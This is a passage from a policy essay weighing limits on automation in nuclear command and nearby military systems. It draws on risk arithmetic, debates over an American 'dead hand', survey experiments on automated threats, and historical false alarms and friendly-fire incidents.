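Here *a* is the risk that the state's own error starts the catastrophe, and *b* is the risk that the rival's error does. *c* is the risk that automated systems start it by interacting, as in the strait, when neither side's machines have failed. *d* is the risk of a deliberate attack that the state invites by being or seeming weak. Each case counts once, under the event that sets it off, as with the three routes to catastrophe.

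Restraint lowers *a* and *c* and may raise *d*. With *b* held fixed, it reduces the total risk if *a* and *c* together fall by more than *d* rises. The following figures are illustrative, in percent per year. Nobody knows the true values, and they could easily be ten times higher or lower.

| Source of risk | Before restraint | After restraint |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: the state's own error | 0.3 | 0.1 |
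| *b*: the rival's error | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *c*: interaction of automated systems | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *d*: attack invited by weakness | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **0.9** | **0.7** |

In this example, *a* and *c* fall by a combined 0.3 and *d* rises by 0.1, so the total falls by 0.2. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 30 years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 19% instead of 24%. If restraint raises *d* to 0.4, the total returns to 0.9 and the gain disappears. If *d* rises above 0.4, the state's limits on its machines make a catastrophe more likely.

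The rival's error, *b*, is the same in both columns, so it does not affect the difference between them. If the rival is so reckless that *b* is 3.0, the total still falls by 0.2, from 3.6 to 3.4. This is the arithmetic behind the phrase "whatever rivals do". Restraint can look futile to someone who thinks in proportions, because the same measure that removed over a fifth of the risk in the first case removes about an eighteenth in the second.

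The sum omits two things that matter to governments. It counts only catastrophes, so a state could lower its total and still lose a conventional war, along with territory or an ally. It also has no term for attacks provoked by a state's own strength. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a nuclear-armed state facing defeat by much better automated forces might threaten or use nuclear weapons to avoid it. A state that gave up some of its advantage in automated forces would reduce this risk, which is a point in favour of restraint.

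### What the sum leaves to evidence

The example assumes that limits reduce the state's own errors by two-thirds. If the limits did not change *a*, the fall in *c* would only cancel the rise in *d*, and the total would stay at 0.9. Badly chosen limits could increase errors. Schwartz and Horowitz list more accurate early warning among the arguments for automation, because AI can process large amounts of data quickly. If such software were banned, tired officers might miss something it would have caught.

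The limits therefore have to be selective. Horowitz and colleagues want states to use automation to reduce false alarms and accidents and to increase human control. They suggest, for example, that warning software should display what the sensor measured, such as a flash, instead of an interpretation such as "missile strike". The officer then has to work out what the flash means, which takes time but makes blind trust less likely. Kimball, in a speech for the Arms Control Association, proposed keeping AI-assisted software out of target selection for nuclear war plans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, calls in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* for every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Kimball wants states to act together, ideally under a binding agreement, but a government could adopt any of these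 measures alone.

The right limits may also change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) notes that the relationship between AI and stability may shift as knowledge and experience of the systems grow. A rule that lowers *a* today could raise it once the software is more reliable than the officer who checks it.

Most limits put a person between the machine and the next step, so the argument also assumes that people catch errors. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends this assumption in "Salvific User Error", published in the journal *Survival* in 2026. According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, Orlando argues that departures from procedure have saved the world, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report a false alarm as an attack in 1983. On this account, an operator's doubt and fear help to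 keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects. But Horowitz and colleagues caution that keeping a human in the loop is not a complete safeguard. Besides automation bias, they worry that people will lose the skill to take over from the machine.

The next uncertainty is whether *d* stays small. Supporters of restraint can point out that deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, which a state keeps when it requires an officer to approve a drone's attack. Horowitz and colleagues observe that a single nuclear weapon that survives a first strike could destroy a city, so even a low chance of retaliation may be enough to deter. They expect states confident in their second-strike capability to see less benefit in risky automation, and states that doubt theirs to accept more danger. The case for restraint is therefore strongest for states with secure arsenals, which have the least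 need for automation. A government that believes it could lose its missiles in the first minutes of a war will put *d* much higher.

Orlando has a further reason to think *d* would stay small, at least for launch decisions. According to RTVI, he holds that letting AI make them would not make a nuclear power more secure and would expose everyone to catastrophic risk. Because nobody can verify a ban with certainty, potential attackers will suspect that retaliation might be automatic, and that suspicion deters them whether or not the system exists. This ingenious argument is in tension with public promises of human control, because the more a rival believes them, the less it will fear automatic retaliation. The argument also applies much better to launch orders than to submarine-hunting drones or planning software, whose military value depends on what they can actually do.

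Finally, the sum holds *b* fixed, although the rival may respond. It might rush its own systems into service to exploit an opening, and in the example a rise in *b* from 0.3 to 0.5 would wipe out the gain. But *b* could also fall. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that automation threatens its deterrent, it may raise its alert level or delegate launch authority. They cite research suggesting that Chinese officials fear missing a real attack more than they fear a false alarm. If another state kept its drones away from Chinese missile submarines, and Beijing could see this, Chinese commanders would have less reason to prefer a hair-trigger setting.

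Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rely heavily on a response of this kind in *Against racing to AGI*, but their subject is much wider. They argue that no country serves its own interest by racing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. One reason they give is nuclear instability, because a race would leave governments less time to calm crises and reach agreements.

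None of that settles how much autonomy to give a drone. A country could race to AGI and still keep tight limits on its nuclear-adjacent systems, or develop AI slowly and let its existing systems run unsupervised. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also decline to say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. In one of their tables of illustrative payoffs, a state facing a racing rival gets 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back, though they add that the dangers of a race may be worse than those figures imply. They consider such certainty unrealistic and think a state that holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race. Someone who expects a rival to automate regardless can't rely on that conclusion and has to defend restraint using only the fall in *a* and *c*.

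## The arguments for matching rivals and for changing nuclear posture first

Two groups dispute the case for restraint. One thinks that a state must automate because its rivals will otherwise outpace it. The other thinks that limits on autonomy address the smaller danger, and that governments should start with the missiles and the plans for launching them at short notice.

People who want to match rivals make three claims that are easily confused. They say that machine-speed attacks leave people no time to decide, that automatic retaliation preserves deterrence even if the leaders are dead, and that a threat is more believable when nobody can call it off. Each claim supports a different kind of machine, and accepting one does not require accepting the others.

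### Machine speed

The claim about speed is most plausible in conventional war. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, explains the claim using the "OODA loop", the military's term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the cycle faster changes the battlefield before its opponent has reacted to the last change. Ford, who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, cites press reports that an operator using Project Maven can approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. An army limited to 30 would be at a serious disadvantage against one that approves 80, and an opponent that removed human approval altogether would be faster still.

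Ford sees a case for extending this reasoning to one part of nuclear war, "damage limitation", which is the attempt to destroy as many of the enemy's remaining weapons as possible before they are launched, once an all-out exchange has begun. By then the task is mostly to find and hit targets quickly, and he thinks there may be some logic in letting machines do it. But he expects machines to be bad at deterrence and controlling escalation, which depend on the fears and judgements of the leaders on both sides.

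The weak point is the switch to automatic control. Someone must decide that all-out war has begun, and in the opening minutes that decision would rest on sensor data that might be a false alarm. A captain who sets a ship's gun to automatic too early may waste ammunition or, at worst, hit a friendly aircraft, but a president who made the same mistake with nuclear weapons would start the war that the system was meant to limit.

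### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) is the best-known proposal for automatic retaliation. Its argument is based on rivals' missiles and hardly depends on their software. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, but missiles later took half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take indirect routes might hit the command network undetected. The president could then lose the chance to order retaliation, and an enemy who foresaw this might be tempted to attack.

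They consider four options. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, for example by moving land-based missiles by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that their leaders had as little time to respond as the president, in the hope that the shared danger would lead all sides to negotiate. The fourth option is a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the software would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces.

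Five years later, the two men described the system in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A newly elected president would work through attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different design would perform each function that used AI, and a person would step in if their outputs differed.

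Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision without ever having practised it. The manual mode addresses this weakness, but presidents could also rehearse without a machine that is able to launch.

The American system's automatic mode looks more dangerous than Perimeter because it would respond to weapons still in flight, so a false alarm could set it off. Perimeter, by most accounts, waits for nuclear explosions and dead communication links. Requiring several algorithms to agree is sensible, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recalls the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer. He argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape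 for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Several algorithms fed from the same tape would probably have made the same mistake.

Critics replied within weeks. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, objected that people tend to trust machines blindly and that most of the system's data would have to come from simulations, according to a summary by Futurism. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, wanted an American dead hand to "remain a dead issue". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, acknowledged that the response had been mostly critical and said that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to draw readers to the subject. Their first article was less insistent than its title. They wrote that AI was no panacea and that, whichever option the country chose, their main concern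 was the shrinking time for decisions.

Lowther and McGiffin's own first alternative, a secure second-strike capability, solves most of the problem, because a president who has one does not have to decide within six minutes. They object that this means accepting many American deaths in the first strike and radically changing the modernisation plan. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either, because it cannot stop missiles already on their way. At most it might destroy weapons the enemy had held back.

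Even if a country's nuclear weapons survive an attack that kills its leaders, a submarine crew still needs an order from someone. Governments have usually dealt with this by predelegating authority to people. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. An officer with that authority might misuse it, but could also telephone Washington to check whether it had survived.

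### A threat nobody can call off

The claim about credibility goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling. Attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons would be close to suicide, so a threat to do it is hard to believe. Schelling compared such crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will win if the other driver can still steer. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies the idea to automated launch. A computer ignores the consequences of nuclear war unless someone programs it to consider them, so a leader who gives it the decision gives up the ability to back down, as the driver does.

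They tested this idea in the British surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia, which included three experiments. In the scenario, set in 2030, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the first experiment, participants read either that Putin would make the final decision or that a computer would. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

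Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether they would support Britain in crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO held back. The second experiment left out the sentences about who had the final say, because a real system might include an override. The members of parliament (MPs) in the third experiment read this milder wording. Because there were few MPs, each answered questions about both versions, in random order.

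| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Belief in mistaken use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

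In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives a figure of over 13 points for the public's belief in the threat, from a sample of over 1,000. That figure probably comes from the second experiment.

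The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. The shift was only 0.18 on the original seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with. Or they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters.

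The estimates of accident risk make the result stranger, because giving in to a threat makes sense only if it makes a country safer. With Putin in control, the MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 38.5% if NATO crossed the line, and their estimate of the chance of mistaken use if it did not was 26.3%. Backing down therefore reduced the estimated risk by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the automated threat. In the first public sample, too, automation raised both estimates by similar amounts. On these numbers, participants had no more reason to back down from the machine than from Putin. Something else influenced them, perhaps dread or uncertainty, and it is hard to say whether that influence would grow or fade in a real crisis.

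*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, also reports on a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. MPs who read it put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. Either explicit threat raised this to about 39%, so nearly all of the increase came from making the threat explicit and almost none from automation. Explicit threats also had drawbacks, increasing the public's fear of Russia and support for defence spending, and reducing its support for nuclear disarmament.

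Even if these results give an aggressor a reason to automate, they do not show that its target would gain by doing the same. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works against a driver who can still swerve. If Russia's launch were already automatic, an automatic American launch would remove the last person able to prevent nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, wargames to prepare for automated threats, and a public warning that any state caught building an automated launch system will face penalties such as sanctions.

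### Posture before software

People who would start with nuclear posture think the debate over automated launch is largely a distraction. An AI Frontiers article argues that no government is likely to let AI make the launch decision, because opponents could manipulate the system's inputs and politicians do not willingly give up the most important choice of their lives. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance, so armed forces have little need for AI to find them faster.

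Perimeter and the dead-hand proposal show that some governments and strategists have taken delegation seriously. Ford also thinks delegation is unlikely, but treats Perimeter as an exception and would not rule out delegation in North Korea. The argument still holds if delegation sometimes happens, as long as other dangers are larger, and AI Frontiers names three.

The first is arms racing. China has deterred the United States with only 16% as many warheads, but few leaders would feel safe with 16% of a rival's AI capability, because they tend to believe that the winner will take everything. The second is misjudgement. Analysts can count ships and missiles, but they can't easily estimate how a rival's software would perform in battle. Americans once believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. The third is having less time to decide. Boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and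 then manoeuvre towards their target, could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. AI Frontiers therefore argues that governments should regulate these weapons before they worry about AI launching a nuclear strike.

That estimate of lost time may be too pessimistic for countries with good satellites. A boost-glide weapon launches on a large rocket, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. Leaders mainly lose early confirmation by radar and a clear idea of where the weapon is going. Those losses are serious because they make it harder to rule out a false alarm.

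Posture also affects how much harm a false alarm can do. Lin observes that a state which gave up its silo-based missiles, the ones it is most tempted to launch on warning, would obviously reduce the risk from mistaken signs of attack, though he takes no position on whether it should. An essay from the Arms Control Association does call for scrapping American land-based missiles, and describes the delays and cost overruns in the programme to replace them as an opportunity to do so.

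Another advantage of such changes over limits on software is that rivals can see them. Satellite images can show a government building silos and submarines. Nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that runs on it, and Lin concludes that an international agreement to limit military AI would be fundamentally unverifiable, so he puts more trust in limits that states set for themselves.

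Changing nuclear posture can partly replace limits on autonomy as a way to reduce the risk from false alarms. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is roughly the number of serious false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has one such alarm every ten years and a 1 in 100 chance of launching each time. The risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and limits on warning software that halved the number of alarms would lower it by 5 in 10,000. If the country first gave up launch on warning, and so cut the chance of acting to 1 in 1,000, the same limits would lower the risk by only 5 in 100,000, a tenth as much. A government that can do only one should probably change its posture, if it can do so quickly.

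The same reasoning fails for escalation from a conventional war, which Ford considers a greater danger than AI inside nuclear command. He describes leaders in such a war as playing two games at once, one to win the fighting and the other to keep it from becoming nuclear. Software trained to win the first game might attack a command post or, in Lin's example, a satellite that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

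Removing missile silos would not stop either attack. Requiring a senior officer to approve strikes on such command posts or satellites might, and that requirement is a form of bounded autonomy. The posture-first argument is therefore good against limits that cover only the launch order, but much weaker against limits on nuclear-adjacent systems. It still has some force on arms racing, because a navy can restrict where its drones go while racing to build better ones.

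### When automation lowers the risk

Limits also do harm if they keep out software that would prevent a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the State Department by the American research organisation CNA, identifies four areas in which AI might reduce nuclear risk.

AI could make nuclear weapons safer and more secure. Software could spot a compromised component in the supply chain, model what happens to a warhead in a crash or a lightning strike, and flag suspicious behaviour around a storage site. AI could also help nuclear forces survive an attack by improving decoys, detecting intruders in command networks, and reconnecting those networks through commercial or allied satellites.

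AI might also give leaders more time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, senior officials learned of Soviet forces in Cuba at least 36 hours after an American aircraft had photographed them. Software that recognised such preparations sooner would allow a longer discussion. Lastly, AI could help to calm a crisis, for instance by warning that a routine missile test would cross an opponent's red line. McDonnell and colleagues suggest training advisory software to lean towards de-escalation. A future president may have no adviser like Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, who argued against military action in 1962 while most of President Kennedy's advisers favoured steps that could have led to nuclear war.

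These benefits are possibilities drawn from existing research and two one-day workshops, not measured effects. McDonnell and colleagues warn that poor training data, fading human skills or misplaced trust could turn many of them into new risks. They were unsure whether AI in missile defence, planning or conventional forces would raise or lower the danger.

Whether faster communications give a president more time to think depends on how the president uses them. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out a launch order. If faster communications save five of those minutes, the president can spend them thinking. But a frightened president could also launch five minutes earlier, and everyone further down the chain would have less time to question the order.

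Ford makes a stronger case for decision support. A president facing an attack warning today probably has a short menu of prepared strikes and little chance to change it. A good tool could let the president ask to spare certain targets and see how many civilians would die. Ford compares this with what a president has now, not with long discussion among experts, and by that comparison it may well be an improvement. Lin worries that if the process runs automatically from the sensors to a confident recommendation, the president would be in the loop but have no independent information. A government could take account of both points by letting the tool answer questions about the options but not about whether the attack is real.

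Lin also offers six signs that a use of AI is less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can check the output against known facts.
- The wider system still works if the AI fails.
- Separate safeguards can contain the worst failures.

Predicting which parts need replacing does well on this list. So does helping to vet the people who handle nuclear weapons, as long as the software only flags cases for a person to review. The Pentagon checks these people continuously for problems such as debt or drug use. Choosing targets in advance does better than choosing them during a battle, because officers have time to object. Judging an enemy's intentions does badly, because nobody can check the answer until it is too late.

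A state that limits autonomy can keep most of the safer uses, because they already leave the decision to a person. Early warning is the hard case because better software could prevent a mistaken launch, but the stakes are as high as they can be and people have only minutes to check the output. One compromise would be to let the software flag an alarm as possibly false but never raise the alert level by itself. The state would then sometimes be slow to recognise a real attack. A state with a secure second-strike capability could accept that delay much more easily, which is a good reason to fix a vulnerable posture early.

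## What false alarms and weapon accidents show about limits on automation

The case for restraint assumes that limiting automation makes a state's own errors less likely. Past failures are the closest thing to a test of this assumption. Warning systems have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and air defences have shot down friendly aircraft. In some of these cases, investigators recorded what the system reported and what people did next.

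Past false alarms and weapon accidents support some limits on automation much better than others. In 1979 and 1980, American officers caught false alarms because they could compare what a computer showed with data directly from the sensors. In 2003, the crew of a Patriot missile battery had the final say over firing but still killed two British airmen, because they had about a minute to decide and little information to check the computer against.

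### Four nuclear false alarms

The missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland had been working for only days when it picked up echoes from the rising moon on 5 October 1960. The echoes set off a level-five alarm at NORAD, then the highest level. According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's internal history of the radar network, staff treated the alarm as false because the computer did not predict where any missiles would land. Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, but then had to deal with false alarms from passing vehicles and satellites. In Wright's (2015) more dramatic account, *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the radar signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty.

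If a level-five alarm had automatically sent bombers into the air, they would have taken off in response to the moon. A stricter rule that withheld the top alarm until the computer predicted an impact would have prevented the false alarm, and software could have applied that rule without human help.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes test software that "was inexplicably transferred" to the display, whereas the usual account is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard.

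Officers recognized the error by comparing NORAD's display with data from the sensors. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, enclosed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Satellites and some radars sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, as well as to NORAD. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon therefore noticed such contradictions within a minute, and an emergency conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went to their highest alert.

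These details weaken Lin's argument that an AI would almost certainly have taken the test data for a real attack. An AI that received only NORAD's picture probably would have, but even a simple program that also received the direct feeds could have found the contradiction that the officers found. If the military had merged all the data before anyone saw it, the officers would have had no better grounds for doubt than an AI.

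Brown tightened the limits by barring staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. That rule would probably have prevented the alarm, but it did not stop test data from causing errors. In March 1980, during a trial at a radar site that was not yet operational, the system mistook a simulated target for a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

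At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written after an inquiry for the Senate Armed Services Committee, attributes the error to a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending a message formatted like an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was randomly replacing some of those zeros with 2s.

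Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the figures differed between command posts. By then SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The Pacific forces' airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the emergency conference had already set the procedure in motion. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

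The military then tightened its rules for SAC's duty officer, who had been under instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack. He now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data first in most circumstances. If that rule had been in force on 3 June, the crews would probably have stayed in their barracks. If the display itself had triggered a take-off, nuclear bombers would have been in the air.

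Hart and Goldwater still defended the original alert, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and crews can switch their engines off. But the Soviet Union might have seen the alert. When journalists asked whether the alert could set off a chain reaction, a US official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The outcome of the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 depended more on one man's judgement. Sunlight caused Oko, a new and partly automated satellite warning system, to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. He later said he had doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. Su and colleagues cite the case as a warning about immature or poorly tested systems. Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but he was guessing, since a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders might have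 looked much the same.

If Oko had sent its warnings straight to those leaders, Petrov's doubts would have had no effect, though the leaders would still have had to decide how to respond. A stricter rule, under which no satellite report counted as an attack until radar confirmed it, would have depended less on the duty officer's temperament, but it would also have given the leaders several minutes less warning.

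Most false alarms never got this far. Hart and Goldwater found that between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might threaten North America. Only four led to a more senior conference. An old rocket body falling out of orbit caused one, a real Soviet training launch caused another, and the other two were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. None led to the final kind of conference, which brings in the president. The officers were evidently good at dismissing false alarms, but the senators wondered whether they could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of false data.

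### How much one alarm should change a leader's mind

Officers were right to doubt these alarms partly because surprise attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in any given hour is 1 in 1,000,000. Satellites detect 99% of attacks, and in an hour without an attack they have a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which comes to about one every 11 years. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

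P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

In 100 million such hours, there would be 100 attacks, of which the satellites would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of alarms would be real, so a leader who launched at every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of 11.

A radar that also detects 99% of attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only ten of the 1,000 false ones, provided its errors were unrelated to the satellites' errors. When both sensors reported an attack, the chance that it was real would be 98 in 108, or about 91%.

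Suppose instead that the sensors have correlated failures because shared software makes the radar repeat half of the satellites' false alarms. The radar would confirm about 500 false alarms instead of ten, and an attack reported by both sensors would have only about a 16% chance of being real. A leader who did not know about the shared software would see the two sensors agree and be far too sure that the attack was real.

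In a crisis, leaders may have good reason to think an attack is much more likely. The right-hand column of the table uses a higher chance of attack, 1 in 1,000, with the same sensors.

| What the sensors report | Chance of a real attack in quiet times | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites report an attack, with no radar data yet | 9% | 99% |
| Satellites and an independent radar both report it | 91% | Over 99.9% |
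| Both report it, but the radar repeats half the satellites' false alarms | 16% | 99.5% |
| Satellites report it, and an independent radar shows nothing | 0.1% | 50% |

The last row resembles the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, when one source reported an attack and others showed nothing. An alarm that radar doesn't confirm is almost worthless as evidence in quiet times, but in a crisis it still means there are even odds that the attack is real.

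A crisis would probably produce more false alarms too, as both sides moved their forces. But even if false alarms became ten times as common, an unconfirmed satellite alarm would still mean a 91% chance of attack. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only the leaders' estimate, though. If a program like VRYAN has inflated it, the calculation will make them too confident that an attack is under way.

Limits that keep the sensors separate are therefore most useful in ordinary times. They still help in a crisis, because a radar that detects nothing cuts the chance that an attack is real from 99% to 50%. But at 50%, only a state with a secure second-strike capability can easily risk waiting for more evidence.

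### Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft

Evidence of what happens when human approval fails comes from air defences rather than nuclear forces, because no leader has launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm.

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without the crew knowing.

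The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, though people still operated the system. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. They followed their rules and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

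Human approval was already required and did not save the Tornado. Letting the computer fire by itself would have had the same result. The inquiry called for narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, which would have limited the targets and probably saved the aircraft. A ban on firing without a full link to headquarters would also have saved it, but would have left the battery exposed to real missiles.

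Another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the same campaign, killing its pilot. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

In its latest published inquiry, the Navy blamed people more than machines. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and nearly hit the other. Its strike group had arrived only a week earlier and had just faced a volley of Houthi drones and missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. In findings released in December 2025, the Navy called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*.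 The captain had lost situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

An extra requirement for the captain's approval would have changed nothing, because the captain made the mistake. A rule against firing into the corridor that returning aircraft use might have helped. In a much worse case in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, which had an earlier version of the same Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking F-14 and shot it down, killing everyone on board (American Homefront Project, 2025).

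The cases from 2026 are harder to use as evidence. In early March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Most observers suspected a Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, according to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Nobody had published a cause when that article appeared, so the case can't count for or against automation. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected because of what the US military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

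Failing to detect a real attack also kills people. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. Radar had not detected it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). No limit on who may fire could have changed that result, but after such a loss, commanders have good reason to accept more false alarms.

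### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that the theory depends on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part rapidly affects the others, which leaves little time to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these "normal" accidents and concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

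Safeguards may make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow adds the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

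The political scientist Scott Sagan applied normal accident theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive, he treated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as normal accidents and criticised officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the system's design. The details support him. The 1979 alarm came from a test, the false attack in June 1980 came through a message used to check the lines, and the alarm three days later came from the search for the fault. Sagan added that the same errors might have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension. Yet he also concluded, in a passage Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

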